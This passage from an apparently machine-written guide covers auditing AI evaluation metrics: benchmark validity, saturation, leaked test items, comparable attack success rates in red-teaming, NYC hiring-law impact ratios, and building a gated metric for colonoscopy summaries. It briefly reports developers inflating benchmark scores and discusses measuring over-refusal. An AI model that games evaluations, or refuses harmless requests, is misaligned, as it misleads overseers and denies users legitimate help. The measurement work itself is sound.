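| Whether an automated score can replace manual review | Recall on summaries that specialists reject | Partly covered | Enough bad summaries to estimate recall |
| Whether accuracy holds for unusual reports | The metrics above, by type of report | Partly covered | Enough reports of each type |
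| How often doctors notice and correct a wrong summary | None | Uncovered | Any record of what doctors read or checked |

The last column matters because rows marked "partly covered" can need very different work. The hospital can fix the fourth row by having specialists check the judge, and the fifth and sixth by collecting more reports. Only the last row needs a metric that doesn't exist yet. Even a high score by the underlying language model on medical exam questions wouldn't help with any row, because answering exam questions is a different task from extracting facts from a report.

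Several rows may also depend on the same evidence. The first, second and fifth rows all use specialists' judgements as the reference, so one careless specialist could undermine all three. Before relying on either "covered" mark, an auditor should check the specialists' judgements for contradictions, which the pilot did not do.

An existing metric may appear to measure a property without actually doing so. This is most likely when the metric is saturated, its test items have leaked, it disagrees with other metrics for the same property, or its scores depend on the answer format or the system's general ability.

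### Benchmarks with unclear definitions

A benchmark's name is poor evidence of what it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024 and narrowed them to 2,189 by keyword. A language model screened out most of those, and 29 experts then decided which of the remaining papers to include and answered a fixed set of questions about each one.

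About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. Roughly 59% of the papers had either a contested definition or none. An auditor who finds a benchmark of "harmlessness" therefore has to read its test items before deciding which requirement it covers.

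Exact match, which suits short facts better than free text, was by far the most common scoring method. It was the only method in 40.7% of the benchmarks, and 81.3% used it at least in part.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose a hospital tests two products on separate sets of 200 reports, and one gets 82% right while the other gets 85%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +10 percentage points, so the product with the lower score could still be better.

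Test items can also be unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues point to benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers. Similarly, a good score on a colonoscopy test made up of tidy reports wouldn't predict how a model will handle messy ones.

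The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because agreement beyond chance was only moderate (0.52) on the 46 papers that two reviewers assessed. The review also doesn't cover benchmarks published since 2024. But the problems are common enough that an auditor shouldn't assume a published benchmark is valid, even though 53.4% of the papers offered some evidence that their benchmark was.

### Saturated metrics

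Saturation is the state in which most systems score so high that a metric no longer separates them. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used a simple test for it. They took the gap between the best model's score and the median model's, and divided it by the range of possible scores:

$$g = \frac{s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{median}}}{s_{\text{max}} - s_{\text{min}}}$$

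They treated a benchmark as saturated if $g$ was below 0.05. Four of their 56 benchmarks fell below this threshold, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. A benchmark on which the best model scores 98% and the median model 95% would also count as saturated, with a gap of 0.03. The gap can be just as small when every model does badly, so it helps to check the scores themselves.

A saturated metric does little to help a hospital choose between products. It may still work as a gate, where the hospital only needs to know whether one application is good enough. Near the top of the scale, though, mistakes in the reference answers start to matter. If specialists misread 1% of the facts, a perfect application would score about 99%, and many of the errors counted against a very good application would really be the specialists' mistakes. Adding harder reports, such as ones with unusual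 abbreviations, can make the metric informative again.

### Leaked test items

If a developer trains a model on the test items, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how this risk arose with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems built by the research company Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and used it to advertise its o3 model, and the two companies kept their partnership secret until the model's release. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems, and outsiders had no way to check whether it kept that promise. These facts don't show that OpenAI broke it.

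A developer can also inflate scores without any leak. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the company's results for Llama 4 were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. An auditor verifying a published score should therefore confirm that the developer tested the version it sells. Branford and Kraft also mention a suspicion that some developers train on examples chosen to resemble items in SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark. These cases show that developers have an incentive to game benchmarks, but not how often they do it.

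Old test items are the most likely to have been in a model's training data. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

The colonoscopy reports are private, so they are unlikely to have leaked onto the internet. But the application uses a fine-tuned model, and the hospital might have taken the training and test reports from the same archive. Suppose 80 of the 200 test reports were also in the training data. The application gets 78 of those 80 right and 102 of the other 120. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but its accuracy on reports it hasn't seen is 85%, which is the figure that matters for future patients. The auditor should ask for a list of the training reports and remove any of them from the test set. If no list exists, the auditor can change a fact in some old reports, for instance from an 8 mm polyp to a 12 mm one, and check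 whether the summary changes to match.

### Whether benchmarks of the same property agree

Two good measures of the same property should usually rank systems in a similar order. Desai and colleagues checked this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, using up to 1,000 items from each. They then gave each benchmark one of 11 labels, such as "reasoning", "bias" or "refusal", based mainly on what its creators said it measured.

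For every pair of benchmarks, they compared the two rankings of the models using the Spearman correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks on the two benchmarks and there are $n$ models without ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Suppose one benchmark ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks the same models 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The correlation ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

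Before comparing the rankings, they removed the four saturated benchmarks and another four whose results were distorted by format problems. Among the remaining 48, capability benchmarks with the same label mostly agreed, but safety benchmarks with the same label often didn't, and their average correlation was 0.29 lower. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative. An auditor who runs only one bias benchmark could therefore find the same model relatively biased or relatively unbiased, depending on the benchmark.

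Desai and colleagues also looked at answers to individual questions, using a model from educational testing. It gives each AI model $m$ an ability $\theta_m$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $b_i$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

They fitted this to each pair of benchmarks twice, first with one ability per AI model and then with a separate ability for each benchmark. If two abilities predict held-back answers much better than one, the benchmarks probably measure different things. For pairs with the same label, using two abilities raised AUROC by an average of 0.012 for capability benchmarks and 0.032 for safety benchmarks.

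Weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that any of them is bad. Desai and colleagues caution that a safety property may have several parts that vary independently, and that it can depend on the task, the user and the standard applied. They compare this with the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs that need not vary together. For example, two bias benchmarks could both be sound if one covers stereotypes and the other covers hiring decisions. When agreement is weak, the auditor should read the items, work out which part of the property each benchmark covers, and give each part its own row in the coverage table.

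### Scores that depend on general ability

Strong agreement between benchmarks can also mislead. Desai and colleagues found that reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. The benchmarks may all measure the same thing, or reasoning and knowledge may be different abilities that improve together as models get better. Height and reading ability also increase together in children aged 5 to 15, but measuring a child's height is not a way to test reading. Desai and colleagues didn't remove the effect of general ability from their comparison, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

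General ability is a more serious problem when it largely determines a safety score. BBQ is a widely used test of social bias. In one question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be bad at reasoning.

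The rankings suggest that BBQ accuracy depends heavily on reasoning. Its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Part of this difference may arise because the other bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another, but BBQ's questions also make it plausible that reasoning affects accuracy. A developer could therefore raise a model's BBQ accuracy by improving its reasoning, without making it any less biased. BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark reported at the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If it is the only evidence, an auditor should mark bias as partly covered at best. BBQ also has a separate bias score, which developers report less often.

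Another bias benchmark, from the DecodingTrust collection, has models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and compares the predictions by race and gender. More knowledgeable models tended to do worse, perhaps because their predictions better reflect real income differences between groups.

Over-refusal metrics, by contrast, add information that refusal metrics lack. Refusal benchmarks measure how often a model declines harmful requests, while over-refusal benchmarks, like Changi Airport's metric for its chatbot, check whether it still answers harmless ones. Models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. Allowing two abilities instead of one improved predictions more for these pairs than for any other combination of labels. The over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench also agreed much better with other over-refusal benchmarks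 than with any group of capability benchmarks it was compared with.

### Scores that depend on format

The format of a test can also affect the ranking. bAbI, one of the four benchmarks removed for format problems, has an instruction to answer in a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions require two-word answers. For example, the expected answer for the route from the office to the garden is "west north". Models that followed the instruction could not get these questions right, and 47 of the 53 models got all 52 wrong.

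Refusals can distort a score in a similar way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions on WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build dangerous weapons. The scoring counted each refusal as a wrong answer, so the result doesn't show how much the model knows. An auditor who needs to know what would happen if someone got around the refusals has to measure what the model knows separately from its willingness to answer.

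Desai and colleagues also tested whether a shared format or a shared label better predicted agreement between benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.28 against 0.14. When they distinguished only between LLM judges and all other scoring, a shared label no longer predicted higher agreement. But every LLM-judged benchmark in this test was about refusal, and only one refusal benchmark used another format, so the test can't cleanly separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the subject. Stronger evidence comes from the bias benchmarks, where scores for race and gender from the same benchmark agreed far better than scores for gender from two different benchmarks. This suggests that a benchmark's design matters more than the group it covers.

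The main results held when Desai and colleagues analysed older and newer models separately. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the newer models, so the problem isn't confined to older ones.

An auditor with only one application can't compare rankings of models, but can apply the same idea to that application's outputs. Suppose the hospital's automated score for summaries correlates at 0.25 with specialists' ratings and at 0.60 with summary length. The score mostly reflects length, so it shouldn't replace manual review. To check for format effects, the auditor can have the application present the same facts as a list and as a paragraph, and see whether the score changes.

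### When attack success rates are comparable

Testers who try to make a system produce prohibited output often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a scorer judges successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of these rates, between systems or before and after a fix, don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

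They start from a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. If the 65% were a two-year survival rate, the comparison would be invalid, however many patients took part. Attack success rates often have the same problem because testers count success differently. Suppose each attempt to get a prohibited response succeeds 10% of the time on system A and 30% of the time on system B. One tester makes ten independent attempts at each prohibited request on system A and counts the request as a success if any attempt works. The expected rate is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. Another tester makes one attempt per request on system B and reports 30%. System A looks more than twice as vulnerable as system B, although it is safer.

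The first condition for a fair comparison is that the two rates estimate comparable quantities. The testers have to agree on what counts as prohibited output, which requests they care about, what resources the attacker has and how to combine the results of repeated attempts. Their definitions also have to capture what they want to measure, however precise they are. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly definition that counts a response as bad if it contains the word "hibiscus".

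The second condition is that each rate is a valid measurement of that quantity. A scorer's mistakes can create a difference where none exists. If the true success rate is $a$, and the scorer recognises a share $s$ of real successes but also counts a share $f$ of failures as successes, the expected result is

$$\hat{a} = sa + f(1 - a)$$

Suppose the true success rate is 10% for both systems and the scorer correctly counts 90% of real successes. It also wrongly counts as successes 5% of the first system's safe responses and 20% of the second's, perhaps because the second system discusses a request at length before declining it. The reported rates will be 13.5% and 27%. More attempts would narrow the confidence intervals around these figures but would not correct the scorer's errors.

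To test whether a fix worked, an auditor should use the same requests, number of attempts and scorer on both versions of the system, and have people check a sample of the scorer's decisions for each. Some of the requests should be ones the developer hasn't seen. Otherwise, a fix that blocks only the known requests could reduce the rate to zero while leaving the system almost as vulnerable as before.

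### The impact ratio in New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 requires an impact ratio, which compares groups' selection rates but leaves much of fairness unmeasured. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to calculate the ratio separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

Imagine a tool that screens 100 applicants from each of two groups. Thirty people in each group are qualified, and the tool selects 30 from each:

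| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Selected | 30 | 30 |
| Qualified | 30 | 30 |
| Qualified and selected | 27 | 9 |
| Qualified but rejected | 3 | 21 |
| Unqualified but selected | 3 | 21 |

The selection rate is 30% for both groups, so the impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.30 = 1.0, the best possible value. But a qualified person has a 90% chance of selection in group A and a 30% chance in group B. The tool works well for group A, but for group B it is no better than drawing 30 names at random, which would also pick nine qualified people on average. The employer may then notice that most of the people selected from group B can't do the job, and blame the group instead of the tool.

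In a coverage table, the impact ratio would cover the requirement "Find out whether the tool selects each group at similar rates" but not "Find out whether qualified people in each group have the same chance of selection". A comment in New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* made a similar objection to the draft rule, arguing that an auditor also has to consider whether the scores are valid.

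The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions, calls the required calculations a minimum, so auditors can go further. The obstacle is usually a lack of data. Calculating recall for each group requires knowing who was qualified, but an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. An auditor could ask trained assessors to review a random sample of selected and rejected applicants without seeing the tool's decisions or the applicants' groups, though the assessors may be biased themselves.

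For tools that give scores, the rule has a second version of the ratio, which compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and half of each scores above the median, but 18 of the 20 highest scorers come from group A. The official ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only those 20, the ratio of interview rates is 2/18, or about 0.11.

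The ratio is also unreliable for small groups. In one of the rule's examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor may leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and publish the numbers. Leaving out a group avoids a meaningless ratio, but its members still don't learn whether the tool treats them fairly.

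The law doesn't require an employer to do anything about a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing problems with how the city handled complaints and checked compliance.

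### When fairness metrics disagree

The impact ratio can also indicate a problem when other metrics don't. In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders applied several common metrics to a model that predicts from 1994 US census data whether a person has a high income. The impact ratio was 0.37 for women and 0.61 for non-white people, which indicated bias against both groups. But people who did have high incomes were about equally likely to get a correct prediction whatever their sex or ethnicity, and a popular fairness toolkit reported no bias on that measure.

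The same toolkit also gave conflicting results for ethnicity. It compared the two groups' rates of favourable predictions, roughly 13% and 20%, in two ways. The difference of 7 percentage points was within its limit, but the ratio between the rates counted as bias. Both calculations are correct, but a ratio makes a gap between low rates look larger.

High incomes were much more common among men than among women in the data, so a model can't both predict them at equal rates and make similar errors for each sex. The auditor has to choose between the two, because more data won't resolve a disagreement like this. Measures based on errors also assume that the recorded outcomes are a fair standard. If a hiring tool learns from managers who rejected good female candidates, it can match those managers' decisions equally well for both sexes and still be unfair to women.

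Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that auditors should also compare the training data with the population and look at what happens after deployment. Two of the three work for an audit firm that sells this approach, and the paper's finding that the data over-represented men and white people came from comparing 1994 data with a much later census. The general point still holds, because an employer known for not hiring women might attract only a few exceptionally strong female applicants, and no metric based on the applicants alone would count the women who never applied.

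### Choosing how to respond to a gap

For each requirement that the existing metrics don't fully cover, the auditor has five options. Borrowing a metric from another field or product usually takes the least work. For example, a hiring auditor can borrow recall from medical testing and calculate it for each group of qualified applicants. Borrowing works when the property being measured is the same in both settings, but the auditor still has to check that the metric is valid in the new one.

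If a metric measures the right property but in the wrong unit or on the wrong cases, the auditor can adapt it. For a tool that scores applicants, this might mean replacing the median with the employer's actual cut-off. Results from an adapted metric are no longer comparable with published results, so it makes sense to report the original metric as well. If the law requires the original, the auditor has to keep it regardless.

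When a property has several parts, auditors can combine metrics, as with refusal and over-refusal. The measures needn't all be quantitative. For Local Law 144, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* adds tests of statistical significance to the impact ratio. It also has auditors check whether someone at the company is accountable for bias and has the power to change the product, and whether the company has assessed the risks. These checks can improve the metric. If the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should ask whether the selection rate takes this into account.

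Deriving a new metric takes the most work, since the auditor has to define the property, build an instrument to measure it and show that the instrument is valid. This is worth doing when no existing metric measures the property even approximately and the result could change the decision. In the hospital's case, a new metric is worth deriving for how often doctors notice and correct a wrong summary, since that affects how many errors the hospital can tolerate.

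Finally, the auditor can leave something unmeasured and say so. It would take years to observe whether the application leads to more or fewer cancers, and the hospital has to decide sooner. In the report, the auditor should then name the missing measurement, explain why it is missing and state which conclusions the evidence can't support. Leaving the row out of the table would be worse, because a reader might assume the auditor had checked.

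## Deriving a new metric, step by step

To derive a metric, an auditor decides what a high score should mean, what to observe, how to turn each observation into points and how to combine the points. The auditor also has to know what a trivial system would score and how much the measurement may cost. Auditors often discover mistakes in earlier choices while making later ones, so they usually go through the steps more than once.

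To see why these choices matter, suppose specialists draw up a checklist of ten facts that a summary from the hospital's application should get right. (The real application extracts eight. The checklist and its results below are invented.) A standard completeness score weights each fact equally, so a summary with nine of the ten right scores 0.9, even if the remaining fact is the number of polyps and no doctor could safely use the summary.

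### Definition and indicators

A broad definition such as "completeness", the share of relevant facts that the summary gives correctly, would suit many kinds of medical report. A narrower one, "safe for choosing the follow-up interval", is closer to the hospital's decision but applies only to colonoscopy and depends on current guidelines. If specialists read the highest-scoring summaries and reject some, the definition is probably wrong. Here they would reject summaries with the wrong number of polyps. The auditor can therefore keep completeness but treat a fact as critical if an error in it could lead a doctor to choose the wrong interval. In this example, the critical facts are the number of polyps, the size of the largest and the type of tissue, though real clinicians might add others.

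The indicators are the ten facts. *PRBench* (2025), a set of expert rubrics for legal and financial questions, requires each criterion to cover one thing, have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on, and contain all the information needed to score it. "Describes the polyps correctly" fails the first requirement, because a scorer who finds the number right and the size wrong has to guess. Splitting too finely is also a mistake, because a single error can count twice if the list includes both "number of polyps" and "whether there was more than one". An item that scorers often disagree about may combine several facts, and two items that are almost always right or wrong together probably overlap.

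The indicators should come from the source report, so that omissions count as errors. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. When they found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information. One summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate". An indicator that only checked whether the summary mentioned the condition would have missed this error.

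### Unit and scale

The auditor could score each fact, each summary or each patient. Small units provide more data and show where errors occur, while large ones are closer to what people use. If the unit is too small, the parts may score well even though the whole is unusable. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 11 professional projects made up of 150 subtasks. On a financial project, Claude Opus 5 averaged 88.4 out of 100 on the subtasks, but its final package of documents scored 54.6. All seven systems had lower average scores for final packages than for subtasks. The final scoring added requirements, such as agreement between files, so the unit isn't the only reason for the gap. But scoring one subtask at a time leaves out those requirements. A doctor reads a whole summary, so the hospital's metric should give one score per summary.

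The type of scale determines which calculations make sense. *An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures* (2023) uses the four types that the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens distinguished:

| Scale | What the values show | Example | Suitable ways to summarise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Category | Omission or contradiction | Shares |
| Ordinal | Category and order | Unsafe, needs correction, safe | Shares, median |
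| Interval | Order and size of differences | Temperature in Celsius | Mean, standard deviation |
| Ratio | Differences and a true zero | Number of wrong facts | All of these, and ratios such as "twice as many" |

When ordinal ratings are averaged, the ranking of products can depend on the arbitrary numbers assigned to the ratings. For example, specialists might rate ten summaries from each of two products as "safe", "needs correction" or "unsafe". Product A gets eight "safe" and two "unsafe" ratings, and product B gets five "safe" and five "needs correction". If the three ratings are worth 2, 1 and 0 points, A averages 1.6 and B averages 1.5. If they are worth 10, 8 and 0, A averages 8 and B averages 9. The ranking changes even though both sets of numbers preserve the order of the ratings. Reporting the share of summaries in each category avoids this problem.

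Search researchers have found similar effects. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) replaced the values of common metrics with evenly spaced ranks, which substantially changed both the order of average scores and the results of significance tests. Another researcher, Moffat, criticized the paper, and *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022) replied. Whichever side is right, an auditor should be able to give a reason for every number assigned to a category. Ten equally weighted facts give evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1, and the mean of those scores is a sound measure of how many facts are correct, but not of usefulness, because losing the polyp count does more harm than losing a minor detail.

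### Scoring each fact

The simplest rule scores a fact 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't. Scorers are likely to agree when they use this rule, but it treats a small error the same as a serious one. For polyp size, the auditor might accept a difference of 1 mm unless it crosses the 10 mm threshold at which the guidelines' advice changes.

Partial credit and penalties capture more detail. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives 1 for a criterion that a response meets, 0.5 for one it partly meets, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. One response met one of seven criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored (1 + 3 × 0.5) / 7, or 35.71 out of 100. If the three omissions had been errors, it would have scored 14.29. Penalizing errors more than omissions makes sense where readers would notice a gap but trust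 a wrong statement. If scorers agree on which answers are fully right but not on which are half right, the simpler rule is better.

Penalties also allow good content to make up for dangerous content. *CLR-voyance* (2026), which scores AI advice on hospital patients, adds up positive and negative points and divides by the total positive points available. Its instructions include an example penalty of −5 points for mentioning the wrong medication. If 20 positive points were available, a response that earned them all but also mentioned the wrong medication would still score (20 − 5)/20 = 0.75.

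### Weights or gates

Weights suit facts that doctors would trade off against each other, such as two minor details against one moderately important one. If nothing else can make up for losing a fact, a gate is more suitable.

Rubric writers sometimes use a weight where they seem to need a gate. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a response as invalid if it misses an essential criterion, but gives each essential criterion a weight of 5. In a weighted average with three essential criteria worth 5 points each, four important ones worth 3 and three optional ones worth 1, a response that meets every criterion except one essential one still scores 25/30, or 0.83.

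Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, looked for such problems in 60 rubrics written by human experts. They had a language model play a panel of five specialists, who voted on whether each criterion was essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, the criteria with more weight tended to get fewer votes. Because the panel was simulated, the weights in those ten rubrics may not all be wrong. Aich and colleagues also calculated the largest share of the score that a response could keep after failing one essential criterion, which averaged 95%. That figure partly reflects the length of the rubrics, since each criterion in a rubric of 20 equal ones is worth only 5%. But an auditor can use the calculation to check quickly how little a serious failure can lower a score. For the hospital's ten equal facts, the share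 is 90%.

Increasing the weight of the polyp count helps only up to a point. If the count has a weight of 5 and each of the other nine facts has a weight of 1, a summary that gets only the count wrong scores 9/14, or 0.64. Its score falls below 0.5 only if the count's weight is above 9, but then a summary that gets only the count right scores more than 0.5.

A gate avoids this. Let $c_i$ be 1 if fact $i$ is right and 0 otherwise, and let $w_i$ be its weight. The summary's score is

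$$S = G \times \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $G$ is 1 if every critical fact is right and 0 otherwise. The fraction alone is the summary's completeness. A summary with the wrong number of polyps now scores 0, and one with two minor facts wrong scores 0.8 if the weights are equal.

Weighting critical facts heavily as well would make this score less informative. Whenever $G$ is 1, all the critical facts are right, so their weight just adds the same points to every passing summary. With equal weights, one minor error lowers $S$ from 1 to 0.90. If each of the three critical facts has a weight of 5, the same error lowers $S$ only to 21/22, or about 0.95.

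Liu and colleagues use a similar rule. Agents earn or lose weighted points, but a fatal failure sets the whole project's score to zero. The researchers also publish scores for qualities such as correctness and usability without the zeroing rule, so readers can see what a failed project did well.

Too many gates also make a metric useless. If all ten facts were critical, and each had an independent 96% chance of being right, about a third of summaries would score zero. When summaries that specialists consider usable score zero, the auditor has probably made too many facts critical.

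### Combining the scores of 200 reports

Suppose the auditor tests the application on 200 reports, with equal weights for the ten facts. The application gets 80 of the 2,000 facts wrong, so mean completeness is 0.96. In 14 reports, or 7%, one of the wrong facts is critical. The summaries of these 14 reports contain 20 wrong facts and score zero on $S$. The other 186 summaries contain 60 wrong facts, each of which lowers a score by 0.1, so their scores add up to 186 − 6 = 180. The mean of $S$ is 180/200 = 0.90.

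That mean is hard to interpret alone, because very different applications can have the same one:

| Invented application | Wrong facts | Reports with a critical error | Mean completeness | Mean of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one tested | 80 | 14 (7%) | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| One with many minor errors | 200 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One with few errors, all critical | 20 | 20 (10%) | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Mean completeness alone would rank the most dangerous application first, while reporting only the critical error rate would leave out the 200 minor errors in the second row, which could waste a lot of doctors' time. The auditor should therefore report both, as "mean completeness 0.96; critical errors in 14 of 200 reports (7%)". The 95% confidence interval for the critical error rate runs from about 4% to 11%, so the hospital shouldn't treat 7% as exact.

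Reporting two numbers can make it harder to rank products. *Combining Evaluation Metrics via the Unanimous Improvement Ratio* (2014) relies on the principle that a system is at least as good as another if it does at least as well on every metric. This holds however people weight the metrics. An update with completeness of 0.97 and critical errors in 5% of reports would therefore be an improvement, if the differences aren't due to chance. If one number improves and the other gets worse, the hospital has to decide which matters more.

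### Direction, range and baseline

A higher score is better for completeness but worse for the critical error rate, so the auditor should state the direction beside each metric. Converting the error rate to a "critical accuracy" of 93% would make the directions match, but it would also make the failures less noticeable.

A fixed range, such as 0 to 1, makes a score easier to read but doesn't prevent saturation. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* tested seven products that write up medical consultations, using a quality scale with a maximum of 50. Five had median scores of at least 45.5, which left little room to tell them apart. Setting negative scores to zero causes a similar problem at the bottom of the range, because a bad summary and a terrible one can both get zero.

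The baseline is the score of a system that does nothing useful. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that summarise medical research, sends an empty answer to its LLM judge and requires the judge to mark every criterion "not met". A criterion such as "gives no unsupported advice" would fail this check, since an empty answer meets that criterion.

The hospital also needs a harder baseline, such as a program that ignores the report and writes the most common value for each fact. If that program got 55% of facts right, the application's score of 0.96 would mean it had achieved (0.96 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 91%, of the possible improvement over this baseline. Scoring a second specialist's summaries would show how much further the application could improve.

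### Cost

In *What Matters in a Measure?*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2024) draw on their experience of measuring web search at Microsoft and report that calculating a metric is usually cheap and that labelling accounts for most of the cost. If a specialist takes five minutes to record the ten facts from a report, 200 reports take about 17 hours. Rules can then score each new version of the application with almost no further work. If physicians instead rated every summary with the PDSQI-9 rubric, which typically takes 11 minutes per summary, each version would take about 37 hours.

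Bad results also take longer to explain when the metric is complicated. Thomas and colleagues prefer simple metrics even if they lose some validity, and they suggest labelling separate aspects instead of giving one overall score. Bad results on the hospital's metric are easy to explain because staff can trace every zero to a particular fact.

### A metric for the errors that doctors catch

The same steps can produce a metric for the study in which doctors review summaries with planted errors. The auditor can count a planted critical error as caught if the doctor corrects it before choosing the follow-up interval. The unit is one doctor's response to one planted error, and the score is the share of errors that doctors catch.

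Suppose ten doctors each review 20 summaries, five of which contain a planted error, and together they catch 30 of the 50 errors, or 60%. If they also missed 40% of real errors, an application that makes critical errors in 7% of summaries would leave uncorrected errors in about 2.8% of them (7% × 40%).

The average may hide large differences between doctors. If five doctors caught all 25 of their errors and the other five caught only five of theirs, the hospital should find out what the first group did differently. As a baseline, the auditor should also report how often doctors changed a correct fact in the 15 sound summaries, because a doctor who changed every number would catch every planted error.

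### Properties to require in advance

Before choosing a formula, the auditor can list the properties it must have. The most important is monotonicity, meaning the score never rises when an output gets worse. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) defines it for systems that sort cases into categories by requiring that a correct prediction never lower the score and a wrong one never raise it.

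Reasonable-looking formulas can break this rule. Suppose an auditor averages the severity of the errors in a summary. A summary with one error of severity 5 has an average of 5. Adding a second error of severity 1 lowers the average to 3, so the worse summary gets the better score. The auditor can avoid this by adding up the severities instead of averaging them.

The rule must be stricter for ordered categories. *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the right answers are 3, 4 and 5. One system answers 1, 2 and 3, and another answers 2, 3 and 4. The second is closer every time, but both have zero accuracy and the same correlation with the right answers. A hospital that cares how far a recommended interval is from the right one needs a metric that uses the distance.

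Researchers have used lists of such properties to choose between existing metrics, an approach Pu and colleagues trace to work by Amigó and colleagues in 2009. *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues, 2022) checks common classification metrics against a list and proves which ones have each property. Two of the properties are that only perfect predictions should get the top score and only entirely wrong ones should get the bottom score. Precision lacks the first, because a checker that flags one faulty summary and misses 99 others has perfect precision.

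Another property is a constant baseline, meaning that random predictions get the same average score however often they predict each category. Accuracy doesn't have this property. If 1% of summaries are faulty, a checker that flags 1% of all summaries at random has an expected accuracy of about 98%, while one that flags half at random has 50%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries flagged and the share of sound summaries passed, is 50% on average for both.

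Gösgens and colleagues also proved that no metric can have every property on their list. A metric with a constant baseline can't also behave like a distance, which would limit how much its score can change when the reference labels are slightly wrong. Accuracy, for example, behaves like a distance but lacks a constant baseline. Gösgens and colleagues therefore recommend deciding which property matters less for the task. *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation* (2023) similarly treats such properties as descriptions rather than rules, because they can conflict and valid metrics may lack some of them.

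The hospital's score $S$ deliberately lacks one of these properties. It never rises when a right fact becomes wrong, but a single critical error gives the lowest score, so further errors can't lower it. The gate is designed to work this way, and mean completeness supplies the lost detail. A more serious gap is that invented statements outside the ten facts don't affect $S$, so the auditor still needs the separate measure of unsupported advice.

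### Who sets the definitions and weights

Clinicians should decide which facts are critical, because they know which errors change treatment. The AI Verify Foundation wants subject experts to shape, review and approve a metric's definition and implementation. Managers accountable for the application can then decide how many critical errors are acceptable. The developer can explain how the application works but shouldn't set the weights.

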